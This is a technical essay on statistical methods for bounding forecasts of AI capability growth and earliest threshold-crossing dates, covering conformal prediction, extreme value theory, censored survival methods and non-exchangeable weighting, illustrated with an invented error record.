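1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit a curve q̂(x) for the 1 − α quantile, using only the training set. Here x is whatever the forecaster knows in advance.
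3. For each calibration case, calculate the score Eᵢ = yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ), which is positive if the outcome exceeded the curve.
4. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the correction, Q, with k calculated as for a constant margin.
5. The upper bound for a new case is q̂(x) + Q.

The ranking argument for a constant margin also applies to these scores. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the coverage is at least 1 − α, however badly the curve fits. Q can be negative, which lowers a curve that was too cautious.

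Suppose that the last seven of the example record's nineteen forecasts were for turbulent years, when a new training method was spreading, and that the forecaster could tell this in advance. A quantile curve fitted to other data puts the 90% bound 0.6 doublings above the forecast in quiet years and 1.5 above it in turbulent ones. Subtracting 0.6 from the first twelve errors and 1.5 from the last seven gives the scores. Q is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.1.

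For a new forecast of 3 doublings, the bound is 3.7 in a quiet year and 4.6 in a turbulent one, whereas the constant margin gave 4.6 in both. With a capability threshold at 4.2, the developer can now rule out a crossing in a quiet year at a 10% miss rate, which the constant margin didn't allow. Allowing for the type of year also removes most of the upward drift in the record, reducing the gap between the average early and late error from 1.1 doublings to 0.2.

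The 90% coverage still applies to both types of year together. The only error above its bound in this record, 2.2, came in a turbulent year, so the method missed one of the seven turbulent years and none of the twelve quiet ones. A better curve brings the coverage for each type closer to 90%, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on eleven public data sets with a target of 90%:

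| Method | Average coverage | Average interval length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, constant-width conformal interval | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Neural network quantile curves, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Neural network quantile curves, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Random forest quantile curves, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Random forest quantile curves, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |

The corrected intervals were about a third shorter than the constant-width ones, with nearly the same coverage. They were also shorter than the uncorrected intervals, partly because Romano and colleagues could tune the curves' target levels without losing the coverage guarantee. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) found that the method also typically gave shorter intervals than another conformal version of quantile regression.

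The main difficulty for capability forecasts is that the method needs two sets of data, one to fit the curve and one to correct it. The example used all nineteen errors for the correction, and the curve came from elsewhere. A developer that had only those nineteen errors and used ten to fit the curve would have nine left for the correction. Nine is just enough for a finite 90% bound, and the largest of the nine would set that bound.

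A leaderboard has enough models for both steps, and adding the conformal step to Zhang and colleagues' curves would be straightforward. It would correct the bias from fitting the curve, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the misses in mathematics, because a correction computed from one period's models is valid for the next period's models only if the two sets are exchangeable.

### Intervals from a model of model families

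A forecaster can calculate an interval from a statistical model of how scores arise, instead of correcting a curve with held-out errors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for families of language models, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, whose members differ in size but have similar designs and training data.

In their framework, each family has hidden strengths in four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's ability in each skill is its family's strength plus an amount that depends on the number of parameters and the quantity of training data. Each benchmark draws on the skills in different proportions. To predict a new model's score, a computer repeats three steps many times:

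1. Draw values for the framework's general parameters from their estimated uncertainty.
2. Draw the family's strengths from a distribution based on the scores of its members already tested.
3. Draw a benchmark score for the new model, given these values and the model's size and training data.

The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the prediction interval. A developer who wanted a one-sided 95% bound would take the 95% quantile of the same scores.

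Cai and colleagues fitted the framework to 285 models from 170 families on twelve benchmarks. They then predicted the scores of larger held-out models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, from data that included smaller members of the same families. This resembles a developer's position before a large training run more closely than Zhang and colleagues' test does. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual score, though the paper gives no exact count. Even an exact count couldn't distinguish 95% coverage from 90%, because there were only about ten test models and several shared a base model with another. The test also did not go beyond the largest scale in the data, which included models from other families with up to 180 billion parameters.

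This approach works even when a family has only a few tested members, because it uses information from other families and benchmarks. But it needs assumptions that conformal prediction avoids. Family strengths must follow a bell curve, scores must follow a beta distribution, and size must have the same effect in every family. The theory behind its parameter estimates also assumes a large number of families. If a new model gained more from its size than earlier ones did, the interval would be too low, and the method would not guarantee its coverage.

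More data would not narrow the intervals much, because Cai and colleagues found that most of the width came from the scatter of individual scores, not from uncertainty about the parameters. The intervals were widest on GPQA and MuSR, where scores did not rise cleanly with model size.

### Quantiles beyond the data

None of these methods gives a reliable 99% bound from nineteen errors. To get a finite one, a forecaster has to assume something about errors larger than any in the record.

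Extreme value theory supplies the most common assumption. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare it to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend to follow a bell curve. For most well-known distributions, the values above a high cut-off u approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

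P(error > y, given error > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how spread out the large errors are, and the shape ξ sets how quickly they become rare. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which enormous errors are unusual but possible. When ξ is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and when it is negative, errors have a finite maximum. If a share p of past errors exceeds u, the margin for a smaller miss rate α is

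u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

In the example record, four of the nineteen errors exceed 0.9 doublings, by 0.65 on average. Taking 0.9 as the cut-off and 0.65 as the scale gives these 99% margins:

| Shape ξ | 99% margin (doublings) | Capability relative to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | 2.3 | 5 times |
| 0 | 2.9 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 47 times |

All three shapes fit the four errors about equally well, so the developer's choice of ξ largely determines the margin. The tail has a known end for a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, but a bound of 100 is rarely useful, and time horizons have no such limit.

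Pasche and colleagues combine this theory with conformalized quantile regression. They calculate calibration scores as Romano and colleagues do, fit the Pareto curve to the largest 5% of them, and use it to estimate the correction. Because a simple estimate is often too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the correction. For a 99% bound, this means finding a value that is above the 99.5% quantile with 99.5% confidence, since 0.995 × 0.995 is about 0.99.

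In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and miss rates from 0.1% down to 0.001%, the paper's preferred version met its target in all but one setting, where it fell slightly short. It was often more cautious than necessary. In the hardest setting, with 1,000 calibration cases, the calculation produced no answer in 85% of runs.

They then forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, which has flooded the city several times. They used ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. The standard conformal bounds were infinite at the two highest coverage levels. The new bounds were finite and met their targets. They left out the years after 1999 because the river's flow changed markedly after that. An AI developer needs to forecast the years after such a change, so it can't leave them out.

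Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks conformal prediction's finite-sample guarantee, and that no method can bound quantiles beyond the data without further assumptions. Even their smallest simulation had 50 errors above the cut-off, compared with four in the example record. With only four, a developer could use the Pareto formula to see how much the margin depends on the shape of the tail, but shouldn't report the result as a 99% bound.

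The formula also extrapolates only to rarer errors, not to larger models. Engelke and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Estimating a one-in-a-thousand error from a hundred past errors requires an assumption about the tail of the error distribution, while predicting the score of a model trained with ten times more compute than any in the data requires an assumption about the curve relating scores to compute. One approach they review assumes that the curve's slope, or the rate at which it bends, stays within the range already seen, and calculates the highest and lowest values the curve could reach. A developer could add a margin for scatter to the highest value, but the resulting bound would fail if capabilities began to rise faster with compute than they had before.

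## Turning a capability margin into an earliest crossing date

An upper bound gives the highest capability that models are likely to have on a chosen date. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards instead starts with a fixed capability threshold and needs to know the earliest date on which a model could plausibly reach it.

### Ruling out a crossing by a fixed month

Let Y(h) be the frontier level h months from now, c the capability threshold, and T the month in which the frontier level first reaches c. If the level reaches c in month 7, it is still at or above c in month 12, because it never falls. If it is at or above c in month 12, it got there in month 12 or earlier. Therefore

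T ≤ h exactly when Y(h) ≥ c

A developer who fixes h in advance needs no new method. If the 90% upper bound for month 12 is below c, the developer can rule out a crossing in the next twelve months at a 10% miss rate, because a crossing would put the level above that bound.

Most crossing questions are harder because the quantity can fall back below the threshold. A machine's vibration can exceed a safety limit on Tuesday and drop by Friday, so a forecast for Friday alone can't show whether it crossed. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove that separate forecasts for each date can't determine the probability of such events without an assumption about how the dates are related. A common shortcut is to treat the dates as independent, which would be wrong for a frontier level because it never falls. If its chance of being at or above the threshold is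 5% in month 11 and 10% in month 12, the chance of a crossing by month 12 is 10%, but the shortcut gives 14.5% from those two months alone.

### Reading a date off a curve of bounds

A developer might instead compute an upper bound for every month and find the month in which the bound reaches the threshold. The calculation is similar, but the month now depends on the data rather than being fixed in advance.

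If the developer knew the true 90% quantile of the level in every month, reading the crossing date off the curve would be safe, because the month would be fixed before anyone saw the outcome. In practice, each month's margin is estimated from a few past errors, and some margins will be too small by chance. Margins that are too small keep the curve below the threshold for longer, so the latest and most reassuring dates tend to come from records whose errors happened to be unusually small. Each month's bound has a 10% chance of failing, and the bounds need not all fail together, so the chance that at least one fails can be well above 10%.

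One remedy is to divide the miss rate among the chosen dates so that the bounds hold at all of them together. This is the Bonferroni correction again, and it requires many past errors. According to *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), 95% coverage over five dates requires the 99% quantile at each date, and 95% coverage over twenty dates requires the 99.75% quantile. A developer would need at least 99 past errors for each date with five dates, and at least 399 with twenty.

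A bound for June also covers April and May, so the developer needs bounds only for the dates on which it would change its plans. With nineteen past errors for each of four quarterly dates, it could set four 95% bounds that all hold at once with at least 80% probability.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe another remedy, which uses the largest error along each past path. Adapted to an upper bound, it works like this:

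1. Choose a scale for each month, such as h/12, to allow for errors growing with time.
2. For each past forecast, divide the error in every month by that month's scale and keep only the largest result.
3. Sort these largest results and take the kth smallest, Q, with k calculated as for a constant margin.
4. Set the bound in month h at the forecast plus Q times that month's scale.

Suppose a past forecast was 0.9 doublings too low in month 12, but had already been 0.5 doublings too low in month 4 because of a strong new model. Dividing these errors by 12/12 and 4/12 gives 0.9 and 1.5, and the forecast contributes the larger value, 1.5. The margin is therefore usually larger than one based only on month 12, but the developer doesn't have to divide the miss rate across months.

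The ranking argument now requires whole paths to be exchangeable. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) makes the same assumption and allows any pattern of dependence within a path. But non-overlapping twelve-month paths are as scarce as twelve-month errors. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) needs only a single series, but it assumes that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time), which is doubtful for AI progress.

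### The example in months

The example record contains only twelve-month errors, so turning it into dates requires assuming that each forecast's error grows in proportion to the horizon. Under this assumption, a forecast that was 1.6 doublings too low after twelve months would have been 0.8 too low after six.

The forecast of 3 doublings in a year is 0.25 doublings a month, or one every four months. This is also the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original time-horizon plot. If m is the twelve-month margin, the upper bound rises by 0.25 + m/12 doublings a month and reaches the threshold of 4.2 doublings in month

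h = 4.2 / (0.25 + m/12)

| Coverage | Twelve-month margin (doublings) | Earliest crossing (months) | Latest start for six months of work (month) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central forecast, no margin | 0 | 16.8 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 9.7 | 3.7 |

With the twelve-month bound alone, a developer that accepts a 10% miss rate has to start on the safeguards immediately. With the earliest crossing date, it can wait up to five months, but only if it trusts the added assumption.

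That assumption also removes the problem caused by choosing the month from the data. If errors always follow a straight line from zero, a bound that holds in one month holds in all of them. A weaker assumption, that errors only tend to grow in proportion to time, would give the same dates without the guarantee.

Errors might instead grow with the square root of the horizon, as they do when progress speeds up and slows down at random. The three dates would then be 12.3, 10.7 and 9.1 months. These are close to the dates under the proportional assumption because they all fall near the twelve months over which the forecaster measured the errors. For a threshold 12 doublings away, the 90% date would be 31 months under the proportional assumption and 37 under the square-root one, and the forecaster can't tell from the record which assumption is right.

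The central forecast also assumes that doublings will keep arriving at a constant rate. This is doubtful if some doublings are harder to achieve than others, as Nguyen and Fithian found for time horizons.

### Calibrating on crossing times

A developer can avoid converting levels into dates by recording how wrong past forecasts of crossing dates were. For each forecast, it divides the actual time to crossing by the predicted time. A ratio of 0.5 means the crossing came in half the predicted time. Small ratios are the dangerous errors here, so the developer sorts the ratios from smallest to largest and takes the one at position α(n + 1), rounded down. With nineteen ratios, the 90% bound uses the second smallest and the 95% bound uses the smallest.

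If the errors in the example record grew in proportion to the horizon, the second-smallest ratio would be 3/4.6, or 0.65. Multiplying the central date of 16.8 months by this ratio gives 11.0 months, the same as before. The two methods agree because they rely on the same assumption. With real crossing dates, the ratios would also reflect uneven progress before the crossing.

The ratio method assumes that a forecast of four months and one of four years are equally likely to be off by the same factor. There is some evidence for a multiplicative pattern in small training runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that an ability appeared at about 1.19 times the time of an earlier internal sign. The ratio of actual to forecast time has varied much more in forecasts of AI progress. Most experts who expected AI to match a top team of virologists after 2030 saw it happen within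 months, a ratio of about 0.1 or less. The measurable predictions in *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 1.5.

### Crossings that have not happened yet

Some thresholds in the record will not have been crossed yet, and statisticians call these cases *censored*. If a forecaster predicted a crossing in 20 months and 15 have passed without one, the ratio is above 0.75, but its exact value is unknown.

A censored ratio often doesn't affect the bound, because the bound depends on only one position in the ranked list. If the second-smallest ratio is 0.65, the developer can leave a ratio of "more than 0.75" unresolved, since it will rank above 0.65 anyway. A ratio of "more than 0.3" could end up above or below 0.65, so the developer would have to wait for its final value or treat it as 0.3.

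Scores above a test's ceiling are more troublesome because they hide the large errors that set an upper margin. Suppose the outcomes that produced the two largest errors in the example record, 1.6 and 2.2, had exceeded the ceiling. The developer would know only that both errors were large and would have to treat them as infinite. The 80% margin would still be 1.1, but the 90% margin would be infinite.

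A partly observed outcome can still settle whether a bound held. If the upper bound for December was a time horizon of 10 hours and a model exceeds a 16-hour ceiling in June, the bound has failed, whatever the model's exact score. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) builds a method on this idea. In one example, a patient dies on day 330 after 270 days alive and out of hospital. A predicted range of 100 to 200 such days had already failed by day 230. The method also covers the most severe state a patient has reached so far, which, like the frontier level, never falls.

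Counting only settled cases would bias the results, because upper bounds that fail tend to be settled sooner than those that hold. Mao corrects for this by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to stay under observation until they were settled. The coverage guarantee is approximate and requires a good model of either the censoring or the outcomes.

### Conformalized survival analysis

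Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) develops a lower bound on the time until an event, and an earliest crossing date is a bound of this kind. The method assumes that the researcher knows how long each case could have been followed. A developer knows this because it is the time from each forecast to today.

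The simplest approach treats every uncrossed threshold as if it were crossed today. Real crossings can only come later, so the resulting lower bound is valid, but it can be far too early. When event times and follow-up times have the same exponential distribution, for example, it is half the best possible bound. Candès and colleagues prove that no method can do better for every distribution unless it uses information about how cases become censored.

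Their solution is to use only cases with long enough follow-up. For a developer, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff, say 18 months, without looking at the calibration cases.
2. Keep only forecasts made at least 18 months ago.
3. Cap the crossing times at 18 months. A crossing in month 8 counts as 8, while one in month 20, or one that hasn't happened, counts as 18.
4. Subtract each capped time from the predicted time. A large result means that the crossing came much sooner than predicted.
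5. Sort the results and take the kth smallest, with k calculated as for a constant margin.
6. Subtract it from the new predicted time. If the answer is more than 18 months, report 18.

The second step drops all recent forecasts, including those whose thresholds models have already crossed. If the developer dropped only the uncrossed ones, the record would overrepresent fast crossings. A longer cutoff allows later dates but leaves fewer cases.

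Follow-up may also differ between kinds of forecast. Suppose the developer has followed half its biology forecasts for 18 months but only a tenth of its cybersecurity forecasts. It would then give each cybersecurity forecast it kept five times the weight of a biology one. The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size if the developer knows these shares exactly. If it has to estimate them, coverage is approximately right in large samples as long as either the estimated shares or the model of crossing times is accurate.

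In simulations with a 90% target, this method came close to 90% coverage, while most standard survival models fell short. Candès and colleagues then applied it to 14,861 people with COVID-19, of whom 484 had died of it, using a cutoff of 14 days and a 99% target. Most patients were still alive, so they could not calculate the coverage exactly. They calculated its lowest possible value by counting every uncertain case as a miss, and its highest by counting none as misses. Both were close to 99%. A developer could check its own dates this way, but with far fewer cases the two values might be far apart.

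Later papers extend the method in ways a developer could use. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the cutoff vary from case to case. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (2024) adds a latest date for cases that resemble uncensored ones.

*Conformal prediction regions for multivariate and censored lifetimes* (Bladt, 2026) bounds several event times at once for insurance policies that cover couples. A regulator could treat the first time any model crosses any of several thresholds as the event, and use the same approach to find a date before which that is unlikely. Bladt warns that bounds at different miss rates don't together describe the distribution of the event time. The three dates in the example therefore don't describe the distribution of the crossing date.

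*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) updates the bound for cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose eleven months pass without a crossing in the example. The two fastest past crossings, scaled to this forecast, would have come before then, which leaves seventeen cases. The 90% bound from those seventeen is 11.7 months, so the developer has gained less than a month by passing the original date without a crossing. This calculation ignores scores that arrived in the meantime. Wang and colleagues' method uses such information, and on two public medical data sets it shortened the median interval by up to 60% for predictions at year five.

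### Why the censoring assumptions may fail

Candès and colleagues assume that the cases are independent draws from one population and that a case's follow-up time is unrelated to its event time, given what the forecaster knows about the case. They note that a new treatment introduced during a medical study can break the second assumption, because patients who enter later have both less follow-up and different prospects.

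Faster AI progress would have the same effect. Recent forecasts have short follow-up and, if progress has sped up, short times to crossing. An 18-month cutoff keeps the older forecasts, from the slower period, so the resulting date would be too late. This error is optimistic, whereas simply counting uncrossed thresholds as crossed today usually errs towards caution.

Adding the forecast date to the model doesn't solve the problem, because a forecast made this year can't have 18 months of follow-up. Its chance of being kept is zero and its weight is infinite, so the method returns a bound that rules out nothing.

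The assumption can hold when the evaluator controls the follow-up. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how many responses a language model produces for a prompt before one is unsafe. The method fixes the number of responses to sample for each prompt before sampling begins, and the guarantee would fail if that number were adjusted in reaction to the responses. Capability testing often lacks this separation between follow-up and outcome. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous models, so whether it tests a model may depend on how capable the model seems.

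*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) drops the requirement that cases come from one distribution, but still requires independent censoring with known probabilities. Its bounds apply to the average of the cases so far, so they don't give a developer a bound for the next crossing, which may come sooner than the average.

### Gaps between releases and measurements

The frontier level rises in steps. Suppose a new record model appears every four months and raises the level by one doubling. Growth averages 0.25 doublings a month, but just after a release the level is half a doubling above a trend line drawn through the middle of the steps. The level can therefore cross the threshold two months before the trend line does.

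This error is as large in month 1 as in month 12, which contradicts the proportional assumption. In the example, the 90% margin for month 2 is only 0.27 doublings, too small to cover one such step. For short horizons, a developer should add a fixed amount to the part of the margin that grows with time.

Measurement adds a further delay. METR runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's log for March 2025 to May 2026 has gaps of up to 72 days between new measurements. If the last score below the threshold came in February and the first above it in May, the crossing happened between those dates, and the cautious choice is to record the earliest possible date.

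A model can cross the threshold inside a company before a measurement of it is published. METR published its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview 73 days after the AI Futures Project's date for the model's internal deployment. If the 90% date of 11.0 months referred to published measurements, the same delay would put the internal crossing at about 8.6 months. Future delays could be longer, so a developer would also need a record of past delays, and could divide its miss rate between the estimates of the crossing date and the delay.

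An error in the starting level also moves the date. The 2.3-fold shift in time horizons that ErnestScribbler considered possible is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the growth rate in the example. Such an error would shift forecasts and outcomes together, so it would not appear in the record of past errors. The developer has to allow for it when setting the threshold.

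## When scaling makes past errors a poor guide

Every margin and date calculated so far assumes that the next forecast error is exchangeable with the past ones. There is reason to doubt this for the example record. A straight line fitted to its nineteen errors in date order rises by 0.11 doublings per forecast and reaches 1.6 doublings at the twentieth, which is about the size of the 90% margin. If the drift continues, the next error has a roughly even chance of exceeding that margin, which should happen only one time in ten.

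### How AI development breaks exchangeability

Frontier training runs usually use more compute than any before them, so compute isn't exchangeable. In a random order, the last of twenty runs would be the largest only one time in twenty. The errors can still be exchangeable if the forecasting method is equally accurate at every size, but a developer can't check this for a run larger than any it has seen. A method can also work for most abilities and fail for one, as when more models than expected exceeded Zhang and colleagues' quantile curves on mathematics.

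New training methods can change the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the doubling time of METR's horizons fell from seven months to about three and a half. It links the change to scaled-up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who extrapolated the seven-month trend for a year would have predicted 1.7 doublings and seen 3.4.

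The best guess in the post was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer grow so quickly. One commenter thought growth in the 80% horizon had already returned to its old rate. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, which is evidence against a slowdown so far. If progress does slow, a forecaster who has switched to the fast trend will overestimate by the same 1.7 doublings a year. A single change in training could therefore cause a run of underestimates and later a run of overestimates.

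Changes to a test can also add jumps to the record that are unrelated to forecasting. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 0.6 doublings and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 1.2 doublings. METR expects to make further changes to keep up with rapid progress, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

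Errors shared across models and benchmarks are harder to notice. Suppose a developer collects nineteen errors from nineteen benchmarks in one year and treats them as a full record. Each error combines a part shared by all errors that year and a part of its own. The shared part might arise because one new model did unexpectedly well on everything. If both parts follow bell curves with the same spread, an error from the following year will exceed all nineteen about 15% of the time, three times the 5% expected under the ranking argument. If the errors were almost entirely shared, the chance would approach 50%, because the nineteen would amount to a single observation.

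### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its historical rate.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

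*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR says many of the redacted findings had several plausible interpretations.

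Even this uncertain estimate matters for a margin, because METR's range includes paces at which the 90% margin of 1.6 doublings would hold and others at which it would fail. In the example, the forecaster expects 3 doublings in twelve months, so the margin fails if the actual pace is more than about 1.5 times the expected one. At 1.3 times the expected pace, the error would be only 0.9 doublings. At twice the expected pace, there would be 6 doublings, an error of +3, while the largest error in the record is 2.2. Capability would then reach the threshold of 4.2 doublings in 8.4 months, earlier than even the 95% earliest crossing date of 9.7 months.

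The acceleration may also compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If progress doubles without extra compute, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that research labour has risen roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff reported informally. The calculation is rough, and the self-reports may be too high. But if AI is already doing this much of the work, better models will speed up research further.

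Compounding would undermine the assumption that errors grow in proportion to the forecast horizon. Suppose the pace rises steadily from its forecast value to double that value over twelve months. The error is then about 0.4 doublings after six months and 1.5 after twelve, so doubling the horizon quadruples the error. A developer that scaled up its six-month errors in proportion would make its twelve-month margin half as large as it needs to be.

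Recognising the change took about a year. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* still considered it too early to tell. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. Scores from unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic had models that had crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. By October 2026, a record of twelve-month forecasts would have contained hardly any outcomes for forecasts made after the change.

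Forecasters adapt once they notice a change, which also breaks exchangeability. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues explain that in November, largely because of METR's report, all the project's forecasters expected this in 2027. Errors from the August forecasts come from a method the group no longer uses.

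A forecaster who raises forecasts after underestimates may correct for the bias twice, because the old errors also widen the margin. This is overly cautious but safe. Lowering forecasts after a run of overestimates is dangerous, because the old negative errors keep the margin small even though the new forecasts no longer run high.

### Weighting errors by how relevant they are

Statisticians have developed several ways to relax exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) deals with a change in the mix of cases. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a case in advance, such as its compute or the kind of year. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of x changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given x stays the same.

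The correction gives each past error a weight w(x), which is the probability of x in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. These weights are then scaled to add up to 1, with the unseen error included:

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(xₙ₊₁)]

The developer adds up the scaled weights of the past errors, in order from the smallest error to the largest. The margin is the error at which the total reaches 1 − α. If the scaled weights of all the past errors total less than 1 − α, the margin is infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. If the weights are exactly right, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of past errors.

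Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups whose shares change, and it applies equally to the quiet and turbulent years in the example record. Seven of the nineteen forecasts, or 37%, were for turbulent years. If turbulent years will make up 60% of the future, each turbulent error has a weight of 0.60/0.37, or about 1.63, and each quiet one about 0.63. If the next year is turbulent, that year's unseen error and the past error of 2.2 each have 7.9% of the total weight. Together they exceed 10%, so the 90% margin rises from 1.6 to 2.2.

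If every future year will be turbulent, the twelve quiet errors get zero weight. The other seven support at most 87.5% coverage, so the 90% margin is infinite. If the future contains a kind of year that the record lacks altogether, no errors remain. Tibshirani and colleagues rule this out by assuming overlap, meaning that every kind of case possible under the new conditions was also possible under the old ones. A training run ten times larger than any in the record fails this condition. It had zero probability under the old conditions, so its weight and margin are both infinite.

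Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Without a shift, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes. When the team changed the mix of test cases, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This is good evidence that the correction works when overlap holds. It held here because the team drew the shifted cases from the same data. Even so, one of the two ways of estimating the weights sometimes produced an infinite weight, which the team had to cap.

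Weighting also makes the record effectively smaller. A common approximation for the effective number of errors is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

For the 60% example, this gives about 15 instead of 19. A developer would struggle to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by comparing hundreds of old cases with hundreds of new ones, but a developer has only one planned model. A new training method also breaks the other assumption, that the same x leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

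Handling forecasters who adapt requires a further extension, because their next forecast depends on the errors already in the record. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses this case under the name feedback covariate shift. The proof by Tibshirani and colleagues suggests why a correction is possible in principle. The right weight for each value is the probability that it came last, given the whole set of values, and these probabilities exist for any process that generates data. But to calculate them, a developer would need to know how forecasters react to their mistakes and how AI progress changes, which is more than it needed to know to make the forecast.

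### Giving recent errors more weight

A developer who can't say how conditions have changed may still believe that recent errors are more relevant than old ones, and can give the recent ones more weight. Barber and colleagues analyse this approach in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The developer chooses the weights before seeing the errors. For example, the unseen error could have a weight of 1, the latest past error 0.95, the one before it 0.95², and so on.

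Their guarantee allows for any kind of shift but subtracts a penalty. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets it out,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ)

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of error i after scaling. Z is the whole sequence of cases including the next one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the next one swapped. The distance d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and the penalty disappears. If they are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the next case.

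To see the size of the penalty, suppose the distance is 0.02 for the latest error and grows by 0.02 with each step back, reaching 0.38 for the oldest. Both the distances and the record are invented.

| Decay per forecast | Weight on the unseen error | 90% margin (doublings) | Largest possible loss of coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0% | 1.6 | 19.0 points |
| 0.95 | 7.8% | 2.2 | 15.6 points |
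| 0.8 | 20.2% | Infinite | 7.5 points |

Without decay, a margin intended to give 90% coverage has a guaranteed coverage of only 71%. A decay of 0.95 increases the margin to 2.2 but raises the guarantee to only about 74%. A decay of 0.8 reduces the penalty much further, but the unseen error gets more than a tenth of the weight, so the margin is infinite. It would also be infinite at 80% coverage.

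With equal weights, the nineteen errors are only just enough for a 90% margin of 1.6, so even a decay factor of 0.99 raises the margin to 2.2. With a factor below about 0.92, this record can't give a finite 90% margin. With a factor below 0.9, no record can, however long it is, because the old errors that a longer record adds have almost no weight.

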